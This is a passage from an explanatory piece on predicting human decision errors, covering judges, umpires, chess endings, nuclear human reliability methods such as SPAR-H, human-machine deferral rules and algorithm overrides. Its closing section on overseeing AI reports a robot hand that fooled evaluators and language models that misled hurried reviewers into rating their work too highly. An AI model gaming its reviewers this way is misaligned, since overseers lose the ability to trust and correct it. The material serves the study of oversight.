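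Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical results is due to end. In a talk, they showed a sequence of 21 coin flips of the kind people imagine, with never more than two heads or two tails in a row, and a real sequence of the same length, with a run of five heads and a run of five tails. A judge who has just granted three asylum claims may feel that the next one ought to fail, although several strong claims can easily come in a row. The researchers cannot completely rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong case makes the next one look weak by comparison, but which explanation is right hardly matters for prediction.

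No sensor can check asylum decisions, but the researchers can still show that mistakes occur. If a claim's strength is unrelated to its place in the queue, a consistent judge should grant the same share of claims after a grant as after a refusal. Suppose a judge grants 48% of claims after a grant and 52% after a refusal. Her overall rate of 50% looks unremarkable, but the order of the cases has changed at least 2% of her decisions, though nobody can tell which ones.

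The tendency was stronger after longer streaks, when consecutive cases were similar or came close together, and when the decision-maker had less experience or weaker incentives to be accurate. It was also stronger among moderate decision-makers, whose overall approval rates were presumably less extreme.

In the model of the umpire, the previous call mostly affects the direction of the error. Shrinking the zone by 0.2 inches after a called strike raises the error rate on pitches one inch inside it from 25% to 30% and lowers the rate on pitches one inch outside from 25% to 21%. If both kinds of pitch are equally common, the average error rate rises by only about 0.2 percentage points. Knowing that the last call was a strike would therefore hardly help an observer predict whether the next call will be wrong, but it would help her guess that a wrong call will be a missed strike.

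### How the signs of error differ from chess

Doctors deciding on a test, judges deciding on bail and umpires calling a pitch all choose between two options, one of which is wrong. Blunder potential, the best single predictor of errors in chess endings, is therefore always one half and cannot be used to tell cases apart. The cases differ in how hard it is to see the right option. In chess, that difficulty depends partly on option complexity.

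For umpires, a pitch's distance from the edge of the strike zone measures this difficulty, but calculating it requires the same cameras used to determine the correct call, much as computing blunder potential in chess requires a tablebase. The studies of doctors and judges seem to contradict this pattern, because they find errors where the forecast is most extreme and the case should be easiest. The largest violations in Rambachan and Ludwig's test all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of forecast risk.

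The errors found are concentrated at the extremes of risk partly because of the method. Judges probably make many mistakes in borderline cases too, but when a defendant's forecast risk is close to the judge's threshold, either decision is defensible, so researchers can't show that one was wrong. The test also compares the riskiest people a judge released with the least risky people she jailed, so it is most likely to detect errors at the extremes. These errors are also the most useful to find, because a wrong decision about someone far from the threshold does the most harm.

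The heart-attack study has a close parallel in chess. Experts in Bilalić's experiments missed a better mate because a familiar one was on the board, and doctors apparently missed heart attacks that did not look like the textbook case. Skilled people in both fields rely on familiar patterns because they are usually a good guide.

Experience also helps outside chess, but slowly. With each year since a doctor finished training, the chance that she tested a patient in the highest-risk group rose by 0.58 percentage points, a relative increase of about 1%, and she tested slightly fewer low-risk patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer cannot tell whether doctors learn this on the job or the better ones stay longer in emergency medicine.

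An observer can note some of these features without any reference system, such as whether a patient has chest pain, what the last decision was and how long ago the umpire had a break. Of these, only chest pain had a large effect. Its absence is more useful for predicting errors than its presence, because the dangerous mistakes were among patients without the expected symptoms.

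## Error estimates used in nuclear power and aviation

Researchers who study doctors, judges and umpires analyze past decisions. Engineers who assess the safety of a nuclear plant need to estimate the probability of error on a task before anyone performs it, often for an accident the plant has never had. They call this practice human reliability analysis.

The estimate goes into a larger calculation of how often an accident could damage the reactor core. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling water once in ten years, the backup pumps then fail one time in a thousand, and the operators fail to open an emergency valve in time one time in a hundred. Multiplying these three rates gives core damage about once in a million years. If the operators would actually fail half the time, the result is core damage once in 20,000 years.

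Analysts count an error when operators miss a defined goal, such as opening a valve before the water runs out. They don't count missteps that the operators correct in time.

### Where the numbers came from

The founding reference is Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann completed in 1983. Their Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and assigns each a probability of error. An operator who ticks off items on a long written list has a 0.003 chance of skipping any particular one, so the chance of skipping at least one of twelve items is about 3.5%. The analyst then adjusts for stress and for the chance that somebody notices the slip.

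Swain and Guttmann had few records of real errors in control rooms. They combined these with data from simulators, other industries, military work and laboratory experiments, and filled the gaps with their own judgement.

In the mid-1980s the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams published a quicker method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which rates the task as a whole. The analyst picks the closest of a few generic task types, each with its own error probability, and then identifies the conditions present that make errors more likely. Williams took the largest effect of each condition from the research literature. A shortage of time can multiply the error probability by up to 11, and an unfamiliar situation by up to 17. The analyst judges what proportion *a* of the largest effect *m* applies, and multiplies the probability by (*m* − 1)*a* + 1. For a routine procedure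 with a basic error probability of 0.3%, a time shortage at 40% of its largest effect and unfamiliarity at 25% each contribute a factor of 5, so the estimate is 7.5%. An analyst who put the time shortage at 80% would get 13.5%.

Aviation has used error estimates more selectively. In 2007 Barry Kirwan and Huw Gibson adapted HEART for air traffic controllers. But the authorities that certify airliners have long considered it infeasible to quantify pilots' errors, so manufacturers argue case by case that a trained crew could cope.

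The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has relied heavily on SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for it. The current version dates from 2005. The main report does not make clear where the method's numbers came from, but Boring and Blackman, two researchers at the laboratory, later traced most of them to Swain and Guttmann's THERP handbook. Agreement between SPAR-H and THERP on a task is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

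### A SPAR-H estimate, step by step

The NRC's guidance for its analysts sets out five steps:

1. The analyst decides whether the task is diagnosis (working out what is wrong and what to do), action (doing it) or both. The nominal error rate, meaning the rate in ordinary conditions, is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. If the task involves both, the analyst estimates each part and adds them.
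2. The analyst rates eight performance-shaping factors, each of which has a multiplier for every rating.
3. The analyst multiplies the nominal rate by all eight multipliers, with a correction if three or more of them are above 1.
4. If the crew has already failed at a related task, the analyst raises the estimate.
5. If the result is below 0.00001, the analyst uses 0.00001 instead.

The table gives the multipliers for diagnosis. Normal conditions always have a multiplier of 1.

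| Factor | Worse than normal | Better than normal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 10 if barely adequate, certain failure if inadequate | 0.1 with extra time, 0.01 with far more than needed |
| Stress | 2 if high, 5 if extreme | none |
| Complexity | 2 if moderate, 5 if high | 0.1 if the diagnosis is obvious |
| Experience and training | 10 if low | 0.5 if high |
| Procedures | 5 if poor, 20 if incomplete, 50 if missing | 0.5 if written to guide diagnosis |
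| Equipment and displays | 10 if poor, 50 if missing or misleading | 0.5 if good |
| Fitness for duty | 5 if degraded, certain failure if unfit | none |
| Work processes | 2 if poor | 0.8 if good |

SPAR-H's error estimate changes a thousandfold between the worst and best ratings for available time, fiftyfold for complexity and twentyfold for experience, excluding ratings that treat failure as certain. In solved chess endings, the difficulty of the position was by far the most useful of the three corresponding factors for predicting errors, and the time left on the clock was the least useful. The settings differ, however, because a crew with an hour to spare can check the readings again and call a colleague, whereas a chess player with a minute to spare usually moves at once. SPAR-H also splits what a chess researcher would call difficulty among complexity, procedures and displays.

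### The correction formula

Multiplying can produce impossible answers. A nominal rate of 0.01 with a combined multiplier of 200 would give a probability of 2. When three or more factors are worse than normal, SPAR-H therefore uses

HEP = *N* × *P* / (*N* × (*P* − 1) + 1),

where HEP is the human error probability, *N* the nominal rate and *P* the product of all the multipliers.

Suppose a crew has to diagnose a fault under extreme stress (5), with poor procedures (5), in a moderately complex situation (2), and everything else is normal. Then *P* is 50. Plain multiplication gives an error probability of 0.01 × 50, or 50%, while the formula gives 0.5 / (0.01 × 49 + 1) = 0.5 / 1.49, or about 34%.

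The formula is simpler in odds. The chance of success is 1 − HEP = (1 − *N*) / (*N* × (*P* − 1) + 1). Dividing the chance of error by this cancels the denominators and leaves

HEP / (1 − HEP) = *P* × *N* / (1 − *N*).

In the example, the odds of an error rise from 1:99 to 50:99. Bad conditions multiply these odds by a constant, just as playing skill divides them by a constant in the curve fitted to chess endings.

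SPAR-H applies the correction only when at least three factors are bad, so its estimate can fall when conditions get worse. With no procedures (50) and high stress (2), plain multiplication gives 0.01 × 100 = 1, or certain failure. If the situation is also moderately complex, *P* doubles to 200, the correction applies and the estimate drops to 67%. If the correction were applied in both cases, the estimate would rise from 50% to 67%.

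Constant multipliers also imply that each factor has the same effect whatever the others are. In three-minute chess, however, the effect of skill depended on time pressure. With ten seconds left, the weakest amateurs' odds of erring were about one and a half times those of the strongest, but in the final moments the difference disappeared.

### Estimates against real crews

*The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the NRC published in 2014, reports the main test of these methods. In a full-scale control room simulator in Halden, Norway, 14 crews of licensed operators each handled four simulated accidents, an easy and a hard version of each of two types. Thirteen teams of analysts from regulators, industry and research institutes received detailed descriptions and estimated how likely a crew was to fail at each of 15 tasks. The analysts did not know how the crews had done, and the staff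 who graded the crews did not know the estimates.

In the first type of accident, a tube bursts inside a steam generator, and the crew has to find out which generator is leaking and isolate it. The crews had little trouble with the easy version. In the hard version, the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak had failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not manage the task.

In the second type, the steam generators lose their water supply. If the crew cannot restore it, they have to cool the reactor by releasing its own coolant and pumping in more, and they should start before the generators run dry. Because of simulator problems, only ten crews produced usable data. All ten started in time in the easy version, but seven started too late in the hard one, in which two of the three water-level readings were faulty. The displays still showed how the levels had changed over time, but the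 crews were absorbed in trying to restore the supply and did not question the readings. Similarly, chess experts who have spotted a familiar solution keep looking at the squares relevant to it.

With so few crews, failure counts can identify a hard task but provide little information about an easy one. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 13%. The researchers therefore also ranked the tasks by difficulty, using recordings and interviews as well as failure counts, and gave this ranking more weight for the easy tasks.

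The analysts' estimates for the same task differed widely. After the researchers set aside the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the remaining estimates typically spanned a factor of 100 in the burst-tube accident and a factor of ten or slightly more in the other accident. A factor of 100 means that one team might expect a crew to fail once in a thousand attempts while another expected one failure in ten.

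As a group, the analysts put the four hardest burst-tube tasks in the right order but barely distinguished the five easier ones. Many individual teams got the order wrong, and some teams' estimates for very hard and very easy tasks differed by less than a factor of ten. For the accident with the lost water supply, the group correctly gave the hard version a higher error estimate than the easy one.

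Many estimates for the hardest tasks were too low, but most estimates for the task that seven of ten crews failed were above 10%, high enough to alert a plant's staff to a problem. Some of the low estimates came from teams that identified the right obstacles in their written analysis but did not raise their estimates to match. Others came from treating diagnosis as finished once the crew chose a procedure, although crews kept interpreting readings and making decisions while they followed it.

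No method was consistently cautious or optimistic. A method that gave one of the highest estimates for one task might give one of the lowest for the next. This undermines the common regulatory practice of treating certain methods as safe upper bounds. It also means that a single adjustment could not correct the estimates, as it could if the methods ranked tasks well but were poorly calibrated.

The analysts also overestimated how far one failure leads to another. Most teams used the dependence rules from Swain and Guttmann's handbook, which SPAR-H also uses. If a task has an error probability *p* by itself, then after a related failure it becomes

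- (1 + 19*p*)/20 for low dependence
- (1 + 6*p*)/7 for moderate dependence
- (1 + *p*)/2 for high dependence.

For *p* = 0.01, this gives 6%, 15% and 50.5%. All seven crews that began emergency cooling too late still began it before the core would have been damaged. If the true chance of a second failure had been 50%, all seven would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. Seven successes are too few to rule out a 15% chance. The researchers point out that a developing accident brings new information, which can help a crew correct its first mistake, while the rules are based mostly on fixed features such as whether the same people are using the same procedure.

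The recordings also showed large differences between trained crews, although many analysts assume that detailed emergency procedures make crews behave alike. In one task, the crews had to lower the reactor's pressure quickly. One crew spent five minutes in a meeting about a minor pump problem, took more than 16 minutes in all and missed the time limit. That crew and six others stopped lowering the pressure too early, most by a small margin, because it was falling fast and they had several readings to watch at once.

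In the international study, a difference between two estimates could come from the method or from the people applying it. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up in which several teams applied each method to crews in an American plant's simulator. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) gives the full results. Teams using the same method reached different estimates, partly because they made different assumptions about what the crew would have to do. How analysts describe a task therefore matters at least as much as the formula they apply to it.

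### Data from training simulators

Nuclear operators train in simulators regularly, so researchers can collect data without staging an experiment. According to the NRC's *Want to Improve Simulator Training?*, instructors at the South Texas Project plant have used a program called SACADA since 2013 to write scenarios and debrief crews, and the NRC uses the records to improve its error estimates. By March 2018 the database held 26,153 cases of a crew performing a step, 209 of them (0.8%) unsatisfactory. On average only 12 crews had performed each step, and 93% of the steps had no recorded failure. With so few records per step, nuclear researchers can't estimate each step's error rate separately, as Anderson and colleagues could for single chess positions, so they have to pool different steps that share a feature, such as a missing alarm.

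Kim, Chang and colleagues (2021) estimate error probabilities from SACADA together with HuREX, a Korean simulator database. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) uses simulator data to study digital control rooms, where the older tables may be unreliable. Progress has been slow partly because American plant operators have been reluctant to record and share failures that could count against them. Data from simulator training may also understate some errors, because crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

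Hunter, Pan and colleagues explain that the NRC is exploring a move away from SPAR-H. The candidate replacement, IDHEAS-ECA, dates from 2019. According to the NRC's 2022 report, the method divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams, and the analyst considers how each could fail. This addresses the neglect of diagnosis that the Halden study found.

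The new method also combines bad conditions differently. SPAR-H multiplies their weights, so two conditions with weights of 5 and 3 make an error 15 times as likely before any correction. IDHEAS-ECA starts at 1 and adds the amount by which each weight exceeds 1, so the same two weights make an error 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 times as likely. The NRC hired Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the basis for this rule. The chess clock data fit addition somewhat better than multiplication, but addition predicts that the percentage-point gap between the strongest and weakest amateurs would stay the same under time pressure, and the gap disappeared in the last seconds.

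The NRC has revised its methods quickly since the start of 2025. In a January memo, *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-17*, Smith (2025) announced that NRC staff had used IDHEAS-ECA to re-estimate several of the most important human failures in the agency's plant risk models. The staff recommended improvements to the method and its guidance. The NRC published the data behind the method later that month in *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), and released *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) in July. In November it asked for public comment on new rules for dependence between errors, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (2025).

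The data remain thinnest for the worst conditions, which matter most in an accident. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, built an artificial dataset with the same pattern, in which the mildest conditions had seven to ten entries each and some severe ones had none. They used it to calculate how uncertain the error estimates from a simplified version of IDHEAS-ECA would be. In three example tasks, the upper end of the plausible range was 1.9 to 3.6 times the lower end. That ratio could be five to ten where a key condition had fewer than three entries.

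That uncertainty is small compared with the disagreement among the analysts at Halden, but it covers only the numbers in the tables, not errors in describing the task or choosing the conditions. Much of the disagreement arose in those two steps.

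## Checking and supporting human decisions

Staff at a nuclear plant who find that a task is too error-prone usually have time to rewrite the procedure or improve the display. Someone who predicts an error in a court, a hospital or a chess game has other options too, and each depends on different conditions.

| Response | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Warn the person | A prediction before the choice is final, and a person who would do better by looking again |
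| Give more time | Slack in the schedule, and errors that come from haste |
| Ask for a second opinion | A second person who would not make the same mistake |
| Pass the case to a machine | Estimates of both the person's and the machine's error on that case |
| Change the task | A cause that recurs and that somebody can alter in advance |

### A warning or an answer

When a program has found the best choice, it can show the person that choice or only warn that the decision is important. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment that compared the two. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games. In some games, a program showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only told them that such a moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help.

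Players did better when they were shown the best move or given only a warning than when they got no help. Those who saw the best move did better on that move, but they made more mistakes and took longer on the following moves, because they had reached a position without doing the thinking that normally leads there. Players who got only a warning slowed down and played better on that move and the ones after it. Warnings gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move. Novices gained less from warnings, presumably because they knew that they should look harder but not what to look for.

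The warning seems to work by getting people to use time they already have. A longer time limit alone would do little for players who move immediately, as most did in three-minute endgames. A warning is no use to someone who has no time to think. An answer is better in that case, which is why aircraft collision alerts tell the pilot which way to go.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of warnings, because the program marked moments already identified as critical. A predictor without that information would raise mostly false alarms in ordinary play, and each one would use up time that a chess player needs later. People who receive many false alarms may also start to ignore warnings, which is a reason to warn only about the few riskiest decisions.

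### Dividing cases between people and a machine

A machine that makes fewer errors than people on average can still do worse on particular cases. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, proposed a rule for deciding which cases to hand over. Let *h* be the chance that the person errs on a case and *m* the chance that the machine does. The rule ranks cases by *h* − *m* and gives the machine those at the top. If handing over a case has a fixed cost *c*, the machine should get it only when

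*h* − *m* > *c*.

A simpler and common rule lets the machine decide whenever it is confident and sends the rest to a person, regardless of how well the person would do. In the invented example below, the machine counts as confident when its chance of error is under 10%, and handing over a case carries a penalty of 5 percentage points.

| Case | Person errs | Machine errs | Who decides, by confidence | Who decides, by comparison |
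|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4% | Machine | Person |
| B | 35% | 20% | Person | Machine |
| C | 11% | 8% | Machine | Person |

With 100 cases of each kind, the confidence rule leads to 47 errors and the comparison leads to 32. Most of the difference comes from case B, where the machine has low confidence but the person would do much worse. In case C the machine is slightly better, but not by enough to cover the cost.

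The division of cases depends heavily on the weight given to machine errors and to the person's time. Raghu and colleagues point out that a machine's errors may be harder to notice and correct, and that the people affected may prefer a human decision. They suggest counting each machine error as λ errors. With λ = 1.5 the division is the same as in the table, but with λ = 2 the person also gets case B. A penalty for the person's time shifts cases to the machine. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adds 0.05 errors for each expert the system consults. With that penalty and none on the machine, the machine would get all three cases, including the one where the person is four times as reliable.

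Raghu and colleagues applied their rule to photographs of the retina, which doctors check for eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the machine about 4%. Dividing the images between them in the best way lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The researchers could identify a group of images, 44% of the total, on which the machine made no errors. On about 5% of images, the doctors were more reliable than the machine. Automating the easy images also freed doctors to give the remaining ones second and third readings.

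To help predict human error, researchers trained a network to predict whether doctors would disagree about an image. Disagreement can be observed without knowing the right answer, and it shows where a second opinion can help. If three doctors each have a 10% chance of error and err independently, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the same feature misleads all three, the majority does no better than one doctor, and their agreement hides the error. The missed heart attacks in patients without chest pain may be shared errors of this kind. The chess positions in which no candidate master found the shorter mate are another example, since asking another candidate master would not have helped.

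When the researchers divided the images using true error rates instead of predicted ones, the results were much better. Predicting more accurately who will err on which image might therefore help more than slightly improving the diagnosis program. The researchers calculated all of these results from readings that doctors had already made, and no doctor worked under the rule.

Later researchers have made dividing the cases part of the model's training. David Madras and colleagues introduced this approach, called learning to defer, in 2018. The model learns from past cases which ones to answer and which to pass to an expert. Some recent work, such as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), deals with experts whose accuracy changes over time.

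### How people change once a rule is in force

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a person's chance of error on a case depends on which other cases she sees. Most rules for dividing cases assume that it does not.

Researchers first ran three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all images to a person, those images included 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. If collapsed lungs are equally rare among new images, they would make up about 12% to 16% of what the person sees. In tests on other data, when the researchers made one class very rare in training, that class could account for about 90% of the deferred images.

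In the second part, 226 online participants each sorted 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. The researchers varied only the mix:

| Share of smooth galaxies | Smooth galaxies classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

People did worst on the kind of galaxy they saw most. They may have expected a balanced mix and started to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers, though Pesenti and colleagues regard this explanation as exploratory. In the unbalanced groups, the longer the run before a participant switched answers, the more likely the switch was to be wrong. The umpires and asylum judges showed a similar tendency to reverse their last decision. Researchers studying airport screening have found the opposite pattern, in which people miss the rare dangerous item because nearly everything they see is harmless.

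The participants were not experts, and nobody told them the mix of cases or whether their answers were right. A radiologist who knows the pile is unusual may adjust, and Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people about the mix as one remedy. The direction of the effect in a given job is hard to predict. Still, an error rate measured when doctors read every image may be wrong for doctors who read only the difficult ones. The easy cases may also have served as a rest, as the break between half-innings apparently does for umpires.

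A successful predictor can also distort the data used to retrain it. Suppose doctors err in 30% of cases of a certain type, and warnings bring this down to 15%. A model retrained on the new records would learn that these cases are fairly safe and might stop warning about them, and the errors would return. A hospital could prevent this by withholding the warning in a small random share of cases. This would also show whether the warnings work, but some patients would go without a useful warning.

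### Overriding a recommendation

In many settings an algorithm makes a recommendation and a person may override it. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020, and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk score for a new arrest. Judges overrode 54% of these recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

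A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, which is not a mistake. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. On average, the defendants judges released were 2.4 percentage points more likely to miss court or face a new arrest than those the algorithm would have released, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random, but 10% beat the algorithm.

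These figures depend on estimates of what detained defendants would have done if released, based on the records of more lenient judges. Without those estimates, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several estimation methods gave similar answers, but all of them extrapolate beyond the observed data.

The better judges had about the same age, politics and experience as the others, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of private information. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to news, detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

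A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them. The average judge in these data handled about 610 cases in more than three years and released about 500 defendants. If 16% of released defendants get into trouble, chance alone moves a judge's rate up or down by about 1.6 points, so a real gap of 2.4 points would be hard to establish for any one judge. The problem is worse in a hospital that gives its hardest cases to its best doctors, because a simple count of errors would make those doctors look bad. In solved chess endings, the position predicted errors much better than the players' ratings did. Reviewing kinds of decisions instead of individuals seems fairer and is probably more useful. For example, a court could check detentions of low-risk defendants with an out-of-state address, which the weaker judges weighted too heavily.

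People can also follow advice too readily. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One reason may be that the advice changes who gets blamed for a mistake. According to *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a decision-maker may treat the recommendation as a default and hesitate to depart from it, as when a doctor fears the consequences of departing from recommended procedure.

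In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which reports a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to make an effort as an algorithm improves, so more accurate advice can lead to worse decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) design recommendations that account for how people respond to advice. Their best design assumed that people follow advice only where they are uncertain, and it did better than either the people or the algorithm alone.

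### Errors that people and machines share

That result is unusual. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people did better on average with AI help than without it, but the combination did not beat whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Similarly, Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions did not make professional radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

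*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) offers one explanation. Suppose a forecaster sees a model's forecast but doesn't know how accurate the model is, and she wants to use it in a way that is sure to improve on her own judgment. When her forecast is 60%, the model's forecast is usually about 65%. Today hers is 60% and the model's is 80%, 15 points higher than she would expect, and she could move her forecast by some fraction of those 15 points.

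Whether this is safe depends on how their errors are related. If the model tends to err in the opposite direction from her, or independently of her, and its forecasts have at least some known minimum relation to the truth, a small move always helps on average. If they tend to make the same mistakes, agreement tells her little, and a safe move exists only when

γ < δ × (share of the variation in her forecasts that is noise).

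Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the model's errors and the forecaster's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth. The more the errors overlap, the better the model or the worse the forecaster has to be, and when the gap between them is that large, the model is mostly replacing the forecaster's judgment.

Byun and Wilder then measured the overlap with two of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, using 7,383 human forecasts of events and forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. They also tried different prompts, including one that asked the model to predict people's errors and correct for them. The table gives the correlation between human and model errors and the mean squared error of the best safe combination.

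| Prompt | Events: correlation | Events: combined error | Experiments: correlation | Experiments: combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model, people's forecasts only | – | 0.154 | – | 0.00524 |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.96 | 0.154 | 0.22 | 0.00510 |
| Predict and correct human errors | 0.995 | 0.154 | 0.18 | 0.00520 |
| Contrarian reasoning | 0.50 | 0.153 | −0.34 | 0.00490 |

Asking the model to correct human errors hardly helped. On events, its errors became almost identical to people's. On the experiments, the combined forecast was slightly worse than with the ordinary prompt. Contrarian reasoning worked best and produced the only negative correlation across the prompts and tasks tested, but the gain over people's forecasts was only about 6%.

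The first row shows people's forecasts after the best statistical adjustment for predictable human error, based on how forecasts had compared with results. Before the adjustment, the errors were 0.514 for events and 0.0104 for experiments. The adjustment removed 70% of the error for events and half of the error for experiments, far more than any prompt did. Data on people's past errors seems much more useful than a general-purpose model's guesses, though newer models may guess better than the GPT-5 models, which date from 2025.

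### Steering people away from hard situations

The best choice for a perfect player can be a poor one for someone who has to make the next decision herself. Suppose two moves both keep a win, so a tablebase rates them as equal. On the player's next turn, only one of her twenty options will be sound if she chose the first move, compared with half of them if she chose the second. The formula fitted to solved endings predicts that an amateur would err 56% of the time in the first position and 6% in the second.

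Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, developed a method for deciding when to advise chess players and which move to recommend. They trained a network on 256 million positions from Lichess to predict both the moves that players of a given rating make and the results they get. The program recommends the move with the best expected result, assuming the person then plays as people of that rating usually do. It intervenes where this advice most improves the expected result.

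In simulated games with a single piece of advice, this approach beat Stockfish's recommendation by more than 2 percentage points of expected score for players rated 800, but by only about 0.3 points for players rated 2400. Frequent advice reduced the advantage, because a player who gets help on most moves no longer plays like an unaided human. For 2400-rated players, Stockfish's advice was better once they received advice on more than about 5% of moves.

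The researchers also tested the method on 20 club players, who played 600 games in total. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better with this advice than with Stockfish's or none, and its advantage over Stockfish's exceeded 35 points among the weakest players. The strongest players did equally well with both kinds of advice. These gaps are large because the researchers chose positions in which they expected a gain of at least 20 points. The players also could not ignore the advice, because each game began after the recommended move.

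Changing a task can also mean removing the source of the error. For the Halden crews who did not question faulty water-level readings, a display showing that the readings contradicted their recent trend might have helped more than a general warning to be careful.

### Training on one's own mistakes

Training can focus on the errors a person keeps making. Ashton Anderson, quoted in the University of Toronto's *To err is not just human*, says that a personalised version of Maia could point out the mistakes it correctly predicts a player will make again. Lichess describes a simpler tool in *Learn from your mistakes*. It takes players back to their errors after a game and lets them look for a better move before showing the answer.

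The direct evidence that this kind of training works is encouraging but limited. AI Central's *Experience Beats Analysis* mentions a randomised field experiment at the University of British Columbia in which lessons built from a player's own mistakes worked better than generic ones, but it gives no figures. *New Study Reveals How To Best Improve On Chess.com* reports that reviewing their own games raised the ratings of players rated 1000 to 1600 by 20 points. Chess.com sells such reviews. A 20-point gain raises a player's expected score by only about 0.03 points per game.

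Chess players who choose which games to review tend to choose the wrong ones. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, followed 52,000 players on a large chess site. Feedback on failures improved their later play and feedback on successes made it worse, yet they were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success. Stronger players asked for feedback more often. An error predictor could correct players' preference for reviewing successes by selecting which positions they review.

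Help that is always available can undo the benefit. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week field experiment with more than 200 chess-club students. All received automatic tips at certain moments, and some could also ask the program for the solution at any time. According to Glessmer (2026), who discusses the study, students kept asking for solutions even though they wanted to improve and knew this harmed their learning. About 40% preferred future training without that option.

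## Overseeing AI systems

People also check the work of AI systems by approving code, rating answers and correcting drafts, and developers use many of these judgments in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the preferred kinds of output more likely. If reviewers regularly make the same mistake, training pushes the model towards whatever they wrongly approve.

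Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early case from 2017. Evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. Nobody intended the deception. Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 experiment in which language models misled reviewers with little time or competence into thinking the models' answers and programs were better than they were.

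In chess, an engine far stronger than the players grades their moves. A reviewer of AI work may know less than the system she is checking, and there may be nobody stronger to grade her. Researchers therefore need another way to identify reviewers' mistakes. They have used planted errors, better reviewers, tasks that a computer can check, and outcomes that become known later.

### Planted errors

Researchers who insert an error know where it is, however hard the task. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. In a second round, they saw an AI judge's scores and reasons for the same videos, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away, and 26 of these planted errors passed their checks.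 The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

The experts, who were explicitly asked to verify the AI's scores, marked clear disagreement with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. If 5% of an AI's scores contained errors like these, an expert's objection would be right only about 19% of the time.

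The experts changed only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their rating. But an expert who had already given a good score had nothing to correct when the AI's score was wrong, so a low revision rate is partly desirable. By the study's figures, only about 11 of the 312 ratings moved towards a planted score.

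The experts were probably harder to mislead because they had scored every video themselves in the first round, before they saw the AI's opinion. Someone who approves an AI's draft usually starts from the draft instead.

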